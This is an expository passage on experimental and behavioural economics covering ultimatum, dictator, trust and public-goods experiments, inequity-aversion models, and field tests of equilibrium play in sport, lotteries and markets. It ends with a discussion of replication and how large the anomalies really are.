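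The refusals are stronger evidence against self-interest than the offers. Güth and Kocher point out that, given how often responders refuse, a proposer earns most by offering between 40 and 50 per cent. A selfish proposer with correct beliefs about refusals would therefore offer that much. An equal split can even be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium between two selfish players. If the responder plans to refuse anything less than half, the proposer's best response is to offer half, and the responder loses nothing by this plan because she never has to carry it out. But a responder who turns down $2 gives up $2. Concern for the pair's total earnings can't explain that either, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

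What people consider a fair offer depends on where the money came from. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles in the ultimatum game, proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did for theirs. Hardly any proposers then split the money equally, and responders typically got about a third.

Most of these experiments involved small sums. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). They designed it to encourage low offers so that they would have enough to study. A blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), puts the largest stake at about a year's income. Responders refused only one of 24 offers at that stake, but more than a quarter at the next-largest, about a month's income. Proposers also offered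 a smaller share as the stakes rose.

Responders therefore seem to care about both fairness and money. Turning down a tenth of $410 costs a villager about a month's income, and few people will pay that much to punish a stranger. Stake size affects offers less than it affects rejections. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found almost no effect on ultimatum offers, though few of those studies used stakes as large as the Indian ones.

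### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most participants in the early experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, report ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. These are some of the results:

| Society | Average offer (%) | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
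|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27 | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38 | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

No society behaved as economic man would. Machiguenga and Tsimané responders came close, since they accepted almost every offer, but proposers in those societies offered far more than they needed to. Hadza proposers offered roughly what would earn them the most, but responders often refused. Güth and Kocher note that chimpanzees, tested by other researchers in 2007, come closer to economic man than people do.

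The players seem to have treated the game like situations they knew from daily life. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation, and responders there refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of the camp for others to find and share, and 94 per cent of Aché proposers offered more than 40 per cent.

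Henrich and colleagues also ranked the societies by how much people gain from producing things together and how much they rely on markets. The two rankings explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers, and societies that ranked higher on either tended to offer more. A person's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict their offer. The study is good evidence that groups differ but weaker evidence about why, because it covered few societies and relied on the researchers' own rankings.

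### Giving and trusting

A generous ultimatum offer may come from fairness or from fear of refusal. The dictator game removes that fear, because the other player has to accept whatever the first player gives. Larney and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, in which dictators gave away 28 per cent on average and 36 per cent gave nothing. Dictators give less than the 40 per cent that ultimatum proposers offer, but most still give something, which suggests that both motives are at work.

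In the trust game, the first player can keep some money or hand it to a stranger, and the experimenter multiplies whatever she hands over. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, 2025) describes a version in which she has $5. If she passes it on, the stranger receives $20 and can return $10 or keep everything. A selfish stranger keeps it all, so a selfish first player who expects this keeps her $5.

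People often pass money on. In the more common version, the sender chooses how much to send and the experimenter triples it. In 2011, Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined the results of more than 160 trust experiments and found that senders passed on about half of their money and receivers returned about 37 per cent of what they got. At that rate, each dollar sent brings back about $1.11 on average, so a selfish sender with correct beliefs might send money. But a receiver never profits from returning money to an anonymous stranger in a game played only once.

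### Paying to punish

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a project that benefits everyone in the group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), groups of four students received 20 tokens each per round, and every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens, so contributing nothing was a dominant strategy for a selfish player. But each contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens in total, so each member earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

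In one condition, players could also punish one another by assigning points after seeing what each had contributed. Each point cut the punished player's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first point cost the punisher one token, and larger punishments cost more. Everyone knew the condition would last exactly ten rounds. Selfish players would not pay to punish in the last round, so by backward induction they would never punish, and the option should have made no difference.

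It made a large difference. These are the average contributions out of 20:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, whereas 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more the others punished them. Players in fixed groups have some reason to punish, because it may lead the others to contribute more later. That reason almost disappears when the groups change every round, yet people still punished.

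Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the fixed-group game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could pay one token to remove three of someone else's. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. The cities differed little in how people punished those who contributed less than they did, but a great deal in how often people punished someone who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat, and cities with more of it had lower contributions.

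*Anti-social Punishment*, a forum summary of the study, lists seven cities where punishment did not raise contributions, including Minsk, Istanbul and Riyadh. Revenge is one explanation for punishing contributors. Across the whole sample, people who had received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, but this effect was clear in only about half of the cities. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. People who pay to hurt someone therefore act against their self-interest, but not always to enforce fairness.

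### A payoff function that includes fairness

The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that some people dislike inequality. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her payoff is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0),

where a is the weight she puts on being behind and b the weight on being ahead. A selfish player has a = b = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a is at least as large as b and that b is at least 0 and less than 1.

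Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share s of the money, where s is less than one half. He keeps 1 − s, so he is ahead by 1 − 2s. If she accepts, her payoff is s − a(1 − 2s), and if she refuses, both get nothing and her payoff is 0. She should accept if

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, or s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

With a = 0.5, the lowest share she accepts is 0.5/2, or 25 per cent. If the sum is $10 and he offers her $2, accepting gives her a payoff of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and refusing gives her 0, so refusing is her best response. She is maximising her payoff, just as economic man does. She never refuses half, however much she dislikes being behind, because an equal split doesn't put her behind.

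Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights to match earlier ultimatum experiments:

| Weight on being behind (a) | Share of people (%) | Lowest share they accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 10 | 44 |

A selfish proposer who knows these figures should offer a third, which nine responders in ten will accept. He then expects 0.9 × 2/3, or 60 per cent of the money, compared with 56 per cent if he offers enough for everyone to accept. A proposer whose b is above one half prefers an equal split even without the threat of refusal, because each dollar he gives away costs him a dollar but narrows his lead by two. Fehr and Schmidt assigned a b of 0.6 to 40 per cent of people and a b of 0 or 0.25 to the rest. With these values, the average offer would be 43 per cent, close to the real one. But responders would refuse only 3 per cent of offers, compared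 with 16 per cent in the meta-analysis, so many real proposers must misjudge what responders will accept.

The same function explains why a threat to punish can be credible. In larger groups, the model averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. Suppose three players in Fehr and Gächter's game contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors then have 24 tokens each and the fourth has 44. If each contributor assigns him one punishment point, he ends up with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. If the other two do this, a contributor with a = 1 does best to do it too. Her point costs her one token but cuts his lead over her by 3.4 tokens. Because the model averages over three other players, a third of that cut, 1.13, counts in her payoff, which is more than the token she spends.

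Competition can make the same people look selfish. If several proposers make offers and the responder takes the best one, the model predicts that the responder will get almost everything. A proposer who insists on an equal split just loses the deal to a rival and ends up with nothing, behind the others.

The model also has clear failures. It predicts that a person's lowest acceptable share is the same whether $4 or $400 is being divided, which doesn't fit the results from India. Nor can it explain antisocial punishment. Two players who contribute the same amount have equal earnings before punishment. If one pays a token to remove three of the other's, she ends up two tokens ahead, a gap that in the model she should dislike. She must enjoy being ahead, or want something that depends on more than the money.

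### Do givers choose consistently?

A formula for fairness is useful only if people's unselfish choices follow some stable aim. In an experiment published in 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether they do. They gave 176 students a series of dictator games in which a token could be worth more to one player than to the other. For example, keeping a token might earn the giver one point, while passing it on earned the other player three. As with the Dutch budgets, they then looked for choices that contradicted each other.

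More than 98 per cent of the students made choices that some payoff function could represent exactly or very nearly. Just under half were selfish or close to it. About 30 per cent came closest to equalising the two players' earnings, and the rest came closest to giving the tokens to whoever would earn more from them. Since the students differed so much in what they wanted, no single formula for fairness will describe everyone.

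### Were the parameters made to fit?

Ken Binmore and the economist Avner Shaked argued in 2010 that the ultimatum data largely failed to determine the parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, and that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen values and games that suited it. The value b = 0.6 is an example. In the ultimatum game, anyone with a b above one half offers an equal split, so the offers cannot distinguish 0.51 from 0.9. In a public-goods game like Fehr and Gächter's, the exact number matters. If everyone else contributes everything, keeping back a token earns a player 0.6 but puts her one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers her utility by b. She will contribute only if b is at least 0.6.

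Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism the same year. In their favour, it is harder to find one distribution of preferences that fits several games than to find a separate one for each. But if they chose it knowing how people play those games, its fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann published a better test in 2011. They measured both weights for each person and had the same people play several games. The model predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well, but individuals' behaviour much less well.

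*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for a and 0.33 for b. A responder with the average a would reject any offer below 24 per cent. The estimates vary widely. About 40 per cent of those for a are zero or negative, and among studies that measured both weights, being behind mattered more than being ahead only about 40 per cent of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Estimates of a are also higher when the other player makes decisions too, perhaps because people dislike getting less through someone else's actions more than they dislike inequality itself.

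### Confusion

Some apparent kindness may come from misunderstanding the game. Andreoni estimated in 1995 that about three quarters of participants in his public-goods experiments cooperated, and that about half of these did not understand that they could earn more by contributing nothing.

In 2013 the biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West had some people play a public-goods game without telling them that their contributions benefited anyone else. These players contributed about as much as players in the standard game. Emphasising the benefit to others made people contribute less. In 2016 Burton-Chellew and West, with Claire El Mouden, had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from the money. The players fell into the same types as in games with humans, including "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when their partners do. Those who misunderstood the game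 tended to contribute more, and the usual comprehension questions did not reliably detect them.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats contributions to public goods as evidence of kindness. It also offers another explanation for the decline over repeated rounds, since players may simply be learning how to earn more. Other evidence is harder to attribute to confusion. A responder who refuses $2 only has to understand that $2 is more than nothing, and Güth and Kocher argue that errors cannot account for how often people refuse substantial but unfair offers. The punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to reduce particular people's earnings, and they mostly chose the lowest contributors. A confused player might punish by mistake, but it would be odd for so many to mistakenly target the same people.

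### Scrutiny and norms

The economists Steven Levitt and John List raised a different objection in 2007, that people may behave better in a laboratory than elsewhere because they know a researcher is watching. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had found evidence for this in 1994. When they arranged a dictator game so that not even the experimenters could find out how much each dictator gave, about two thirds gave nothing.

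Being observed explains why people give money better than it explains why they refuse it. In 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick compared ultimatum games in which the experimenters could not identify the responders with games in which a refusal did not reduce the proposer's earnings. Removing the power to punish brought behaviour much closer to the selfish prediction than hiding responders' identities did. In the small-scale societies, Henrich and colleagues talked to many of the players afterwards and concluded that most had not expected their choices to become public. They add that people who refuse money in an ultimatum game usually say they did so deliberately and wanted something besides money.

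Levitt and List's objection leaves open why people care what an observer thinks. One answer is that people follow norms, shared ideas of how one ought to act in a situation. List showed in 2007 how easily the relevant norm can change. About 70 per cent of his dictators gave something when they could only give. About 35 per cent gave when they could also take a dollar from the other player, and only 10 per cent gave when they could take $5. Someone who cares only about who ends up with how much, and who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing, should not stop giving just because she can now also take. The dictators may instead have judged giving nothing by the alternatives, as responders seem to do with low offers, and found it less mean when they could have taken money.

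Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber turned this idea into a prediction in 2013. They asked people to judge how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid them for giving the same answer as most others. In one dictator game, the first player had all the money and could give some away. In another, each player had half and the first could take some of the other's. The possible final amounts were the same, but people judged selfish divisions more harshly when they required taking, and more people chose the equal split in that game. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts the same choices in both games. A model that adds the judgements to the payoffs predicts the difference, but researchers have to measure the judgements again for each new situation.

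Dunning and colleagues apply a similar account to trust. In their view, people hand over the $5 largely because they feel that etiquette and social obligation require it, and they may not particularly want to. In the game with $5, $20 and $10, someone who cares only about her average earnings should trust a stranger if the chance of getting $10 back is above one half. Dunning and Fetchenhauer had found in earlier experiments that people were more willing to trust a stranger than to take a lottery with the same chance of winning. But Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 2004 that people demanded better odds to trust a person than to take a lottery, apparently to avoid being betrayed. The experiments used different procedures, and it is not clear which result is more typical.

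Dunning and colleagues regard all this as a challenge to the rational actor, and it certainly challenges the idea of economic man. A game theorist could still include the discomfort of insulting a stranger in the payoffs, within the limits Guala pointed out, but the model would predict little unless someone had first measured that discomfort.

### How selection can favour unselfish preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari showed in 1992 why selection need not remove people who refuse money, even if refusing it is costly. In their approach, players choose the action that best satisfies their own preferences, but their number of offspring or imitators depends only on material payoffs.

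In Weibull's small ultimatum game, the proposer splits $100 either equally or 90 to 10 in his own favour. If proposers want only money and can tell which responders are resentful enough to refuse $10, they offer those responders $50 and everyone else $10. Resentful responders then earn five times as much as the others and never have to refuse anything, so resentment spreads.

The result changes if proposers cannot recognise resentment. Let r be the share of resentful responders. A lopsided offer earns the proposer $90(1 − r) on average and an equal split earns him $50, so he makes the lopsided offer if r is below 4/9. Resentful responders then get nothing and the others get $10, so resentment dies out. If r is above 4/9, everyone gets $50, and r can drift down by chance. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved more generally in 2001 that when people cannot observe one another's preferences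 and meet at random in a large population, selection tends to favour those who maximise their own material payoff.

Ingela Alger and Weibull dropped the assumption of random meetings in 2013 and derived a type of person they called *Homo moralis*. Such a person gives weight k to what she would earn if the other player did the same as she does, and weight 1 − k to what she actually earns. With k = 0 she is economic man. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating instead of defecting lowers her actual earnings by 1, whatever the other player does, but raises what she would earn if both acted alike by 1. Cooperating is therefore worth k − (1 − k) = 2k − 1 more to her than defecting, so she cooperates if k is above one half.

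To see which k survives, suppose that people meet their own kind with probability m and otherwise meet someone at random. A rare defector among cooperators earns 1 against another defector and 3 against a cooperator, an average of m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. The cooperators earn about 2, so they do better if m is above one half. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, selection favours the preference in which k equals m, even if nobody can observe others' preferences. Selfishness is then stable only when people meet their own kind no more often than they would by chance.

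People tend to learn habits from the families and neighbours they deal with most, so m was probably above zero for much of human history, but nobody knows how far above. Researchers can more easily look for a positive k in people today. Nunnari and Pozzi note that Alger and Boris van Leeuwen added a concern of this kind to Fehr and Schmidt's function in 2021. In their laboratory games, many participants' choices fitted a mixture of the two motives better than either alone.

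## Experience, stakes and play outside the laboratory

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students who had never played the game and could win only small sums. Defenders of the standard model reply that it should hold for people who know a game well and have something at stake. Binmore (2006) reports that game theory usually works fairly well in the laboratory if the problem is not too complex and is clearly presented, the rewards are adequate, and participants have ample time to learn by trial and error.

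This defence is true by definition if economists can wait until they see whether people reached equilibrium before deciding what the players' payoffs were, or whether the rewards and time were sufficient. They can therefore test it only as a claim about visible rewards such as money. *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (Hodgson, 2012) argues that experiments have already refuted the general claim that people maximise such rewards, but the defence is narrower. It would count against the defence if well-paid players with years of practice at a simple game kept passing up large gains, or if mistakes did not shrink as people gained experience or had more to win.

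Professional sport is a good place to look, because the players have practised for years and plainly want to win.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing where the ball is going. A right-footed player usually finds it easier to shoot to his own left, and a left-footed player to his own right. This is the kicker's natural side. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 kicks from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. These are the percentages that scored:

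| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

Let g be the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side. A kick there scores 58.3g + 95.0(1 − g) per cent of the time, and a kick to the natural side scores 92.9g + 69.9(1 − g). The two scoring rates are equal at g = 0.42. The same calculation for the goalkeeper gives a probability of 0.39 that the kicker shoots to his weaker side. In equilibrium, just under 80 per cent of kicks score.

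The equilibrium has two testable implications. A player should do equally well on both sides, because a kicker who scored more often on one side should use it more. A player's choices should also follow no pattern over time, because an opponent could exploit one.

Overall, goalkeepers dived to the weaker side 42.3 per cent of the time, against a prediction of 42.0, and kickers shot there 40.0 per cent of the time, against 38.5. Palacios-Huerta also tested for unequal success rates among the 42 players who had each taken or faced at least 30 kicks. The test flagged three players. Because it wrongly flags one player in 20, it should flag about two even if everyone plays the equilibrium. He found no pattern over time in the players' choices.

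With so few kicks per player, however, the test can miss large differences. One goalkeeper kept out 13 per cent of kicks when he dived to one side and 35 per cent when he dived to the other, but he faced only 42 kicks, so the difference could still be chance. Palacios-Huerta also counted shots to the centre as shots to the natural side. About 87 per cent of the centre shots scored, compared with about 80 per cent of the others. With only about 106 centre shots, this difference may be chance too, but it would also appear if kickers used the centre too rarely.

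In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) analysed 459 penalty kicks from the French and Italian leagues. Most kickers took five or fewer, so the researchers worked out which predictions still hold when players of different abilities are pooled. One is that kickers should shoot to the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and they did. Neither study could observe the same two players facing each other repeatedly. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) arranged such repeated meetings between junior players, and the results were consistent with the theory.

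### Tennis serves

A tennis server chooses between the receiver's left and right, and the receiver has to guess which. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. Servers won points equally often on both sides, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test with 465,262 serves that a ball-tracking system had recorded in more than 3,000 matches. These are the percentages of points that servers won after a first serve:

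| | Serve to the left | Serve to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Men, from the right side of the court | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Men, from the left side | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Women, from the right side | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| Women, from the left side | 56.6 | 56.0 |

The test compares success in the two serve directions within each match and includes a random element, so the researchers ran it 10,000 times. It rejected equal success for men's first serves in only one run, and for women's in 45 per cent of runs. In equilibrium, the receiver's mixture makes the server do equally well in both directions, just as Column's mixture does for Row in matching pennies. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, serves to higher-ranked players easily passed the test, while serves to lower-ranked players clearly failed it.

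Men and women both switched sides too often. The researchers estimate that a woman who serves equally often to each side would follow a serve to the right with another to the right only 34 per cent of the time, and a man 42 per cent. Higher-ranked men did this less, but among women it did not depend on rank. Deviations therefore mostly shrink with expertise, as the defence predicts, although better players may reach the top partly because they are harder to predict.

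Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They modelled the whole service game, which the server wins by taking at least four points and leading by two. They also included serves aimed at the receiver's body, and let the chance of success depend on the score and on where the server had just served. In equilibrium, every direction must at any given stage give the server the same chance of winning the game. They rejected this prediction for most elite pairs. The best strategy against Novak Djokovic's existing play would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game from 71 to 91.5 per cent.

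Both tennis studies may be right. Serves to the left and right can succeed equally often on average and still differ at particular scores or after particular serves. Small advantages also add up, since a server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62 per cent of games instead of 50. But the 91.5 per cent figure assumes that Djokovic would not adjust to Nadal's new serves. Anderson and colleagues accept that the gains might soon disappear and that only a field experiment could settle the matter, so the figure is probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

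Their explanation is that servers try to win the current point and choose almost optimally given their beliefs, but are mistaken about how well each serve works. If so, these players have a consistent aim and lack only correct beliefs.

Other sports give mixed results too. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. "Minimax" is von Neumann's name for the equilibrium of a game in which one side gains what the other loses. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too seldom. Kovash and Levitt estimated that better choices could win a baseball team up to two more games a year. That is about 1 per cent of a season, which is a small error for a theorist who wants an approximate prediction but matters to the team.

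### A lottery in Sweden

Amateurs can also come close to an equilibrium they could not calculate. In early 2007, the Swedish state gambling company ran a daily lottery in which people chose whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The winner was the person who chose the lowest number that nobody else had chosen. In 2011, Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer published a study of the lottery's first seven weeks. The game is a good test of equilibrium play because everyone wants to win and players have little opportunity to be kind to one another.

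Low numbers are good only if others avoid them. Suppose the number of entrants varies randomly around an average, following a Poisson distribution, and an average of x₁ people choose 1 and x₂ choose 2. Choosing 1 wins if nobody else does, which has probability e^(−x₁). Choosing 2 wins if nobody else chooses it and the number of people choosing 1 is anything but one, which has probability e^(−x₂)(1 − x₁e^(−x₁)). In equilibrium these are equal, so

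e^(x₂) = e^(x₁) − x₁,

and the same formula links each number to the next. If an average of seven people enter, each should choose the numbers from 1 to 6 with probabilities of about 30, 25, 20, 14, 8 and 2 per cent, and hardly ever go higher. The Swedish game had about 54,000 entries a day. In equilibrium, only about eleven of them would be for the number 1, and almost none would be above 5,500.

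At first, people chose very low and very high numbers too often. Over the seven weeks their choices moved towards the equilibrium, though not all the way. Erik Mohlin, Östling and Wang later found that a simple rule, in which people imitate numbers close to recent winners, explained the movement well. The defence relies on this kind of learning, which requires no insight into the game.

### Does the skill transfer?

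If professionals play the equilibrium because they understand randomising in general, they should also play it in an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported in *Experientia Docet* that professional footballers came very close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game with the same structure as a penalty kick, while college students did not.

In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) tried to extend the finding to other professionals. They recruited students, bridge players, poker players at the World Series of Poker and footballers from three American teams. In one game, each player showed a red or a black card, and in equilibrium both show red two thirds of the time. Students showed red 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent. More than half of each group departed from the equilibrium by more than chance could easily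 explain. The footballers, who played a game with four cards, did no better than the other groups.

The poker players, who had earned an average of about $120,000 from poker the year before, also failed to exploit a weak opponent. Against a computer that chose red and black equally often, the best strategy would have won 75 per cent of the money, but they won 51 per cent. When the researchers asked twelve of the footballers whether the card game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalty kicks.

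*Does Experience Teach?* (Wooders, 2010), a re-analysis of the Spanish data, also casts doubt on the original result. Professionals who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. As a result, their overall frequencies were closer to the equilibrium than random choice would normally produce, since random choices seldom match the expected frequencies exactly, just as 150 rolls of a die seldom give exactly 25 sixes. On these measures, the students were closer to equilibrium play than the professionals.

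FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the experiment by Levitt and colleagues as the only attempt to replicate *Experientia Docet*, and records it as a failure. The experiment was not an exact copy, since its American footballers played fewer rounds, in their locker rooms, against teammates. Even so, the evidence for a general skill at randomising is weak. Experience seems to teach people how to play a particular game, so a theorist cannot assume that experts in one game will play the equilibrium of another.

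### Experienced traders

Markets give people another chance to learn. In the endowment effect, people value a thing more once they own it. In a study published in 2003, the economist John List gave each participant at a sports-card show one of two collectable items and offered to swap it for the other. Without the endowment effect, about half should have swapped, because the items were assigned at random. About 45 per cent of professional dealers did, compared with 23 per cent of ordinary collectors. Collectors who traded frequently behaved much like the dealers.

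Dealers may differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with experience. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard addressed this in 2010 by requiring only some participants to swap what they owned in a series of exchanges. In a later test, the effect disappeared among them. Engelmann and Hollard concluded that people hold on to things largely because they are wary of trading, and that practice can overcome this wariness. But they added that real markets may not give people much reason to practise, because someone who avoids trading never discovers that it is harmless.

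In a 2026 interview with Sean Carroll (*Colin Camerer on the Neuroscience of Economic Thinking*), Camerer calls the perfectly rational chooser a limiting case that people with extraordinary experience, such as wine experts, may approach. Traders in asset markets fit this description, but only while conditions stay the same. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* (Miller, 2002) notes that in earlier experiments new traders produced price bubbles, while sufficiently experienced ones traded near the equilibrium price. In 2008, however, Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith restarted bubbles among experienced traders by giving them more cash and making the dividends more uncertain.

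Experience also has mixed effects on the winner's curse. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million to any company, and three companies estimate its value at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bids its estimate, the winner pays $120 million and loses $20 million. A bidder should therefore ask what the field is worth if every rival has a lower estimate, and bid less. In 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars containing $8 in coins to business students. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

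In 1989, Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that construction executives who bid for contracts suffered the winner's curse in the laboratory much as students did. Later interviews suggested that the executives avoided it at work through rules specific to their trade, including ways to withdraw a mistaken bid. Glenn Harrison and List reported in 2008 that card dealers avoided the curse when bidding in their usual role but not in an unfamiliar one.

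Practice with a simple problem is sometimes not enough. In another of Samuelson and Bazerman's problems, a company is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with equal chances, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any bid that covers it. If he accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth between 0 and 60 to him, an average of 30, and so an average of 45 to the buyer. On average, the buyer loses a quarter of any accepted bid, so the best bid is zero. Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had business students play this 20 times, seeing the result after each round, and only a handful learned to stop bidding. A bid of 60 makes money in one accepted case in three, so the result of a single round can be misleading. This counts against the defence unless "ample time" means more than 20 rounds, in which case an economist would have to say how many more.

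### Higher stakes

Large rewards are less effective than the defence suggests. In a study published in 2023, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi four kinds of reasoning problem that people often get wrong, and offered some students about a month's income for correct answers. These students took about 40 per cent longer but did little or no better than the rest. Higher stakes can therefore make people more selfish, as happened with the Indian villagers in the ultimatum game, without improving their reasoning.

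### Replication and the size of the anomalies

The standard model would need no defence if the laboratory results against economic man were flukes, so it matters how often experiments replicate. A team led by Camerer repeated 18 economics experiments from two leading journals and reported in 2016 that 11 again produced a clear effect in the same direction. The effects averaged about two thirds of their original size. A second project in 2018 repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 replicated, with effects about half the original size. More recently, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments and confirmed the results of 54 per cent, again with much smaller effects.

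A new laboratory finding is therefore likely to be exaggerated, and quite possibly wrong. But the best-known anomalies have a stronger record than these averages, because researchers have repeated the experiments often. Thousands of ultimatum games and the 19-country test of prospect theory leave little doubt that people refuse low offers and answer Kahneman and Tversky's questions as the original subjects did.

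The economist David Levine accepts many of these findings but thinks critics overstate their importance. In his 2012 book *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?*, he argues that standard theory predicts well in a great many settings and that its failures are often small when measured by what players lose. In 1997, he and Drew Fudenberg estimated how much players in three sets of experiments lost by not playing optimally, given what they could have learned about their opponents. The average losses were between 3 and 64 cents per player, in games with stakes of $2 to $30. Levine also cites a voting experiment he ran with Thomas Palfrey, in which turnout fell as the electorate grew and rose when the contest was close, as equilibrium predicts.

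Measuring losses is a sensible way to judge individual players, but players can lose little even when the outcome is far from what the theory predicts. In the traveller's dilemma with a 5-cent reward, if two players both claim 300 cents, either could gain at most 4 cents by changing their claim alone, yet the equilibrium claim is 180. A theorist who accepts every outcome in which nobody loses much will rarely be wrong, but often cannot predict what people will do.

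Thaler's objection to Friedman also applies to Levine, since people make many important choices too rarely to learn from them. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer (2021) found an example in the system that assigns applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants submit a ranking, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Yet applicants often ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, although the money came with no conditions. The stakes were high and the best strategy was simple, but hardly anyone goes through the process often enough to learn it.

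People can also rely on someone who has made the choice many times, such as an estate agent. How well this works depends on the adviser's incentives. In a 2008 study, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared houses that American agents sold for clients with houses the agents sold for themselves. The agents left their own houses on the market about nine and a half days longer and sold them for almost 4 per cent more.
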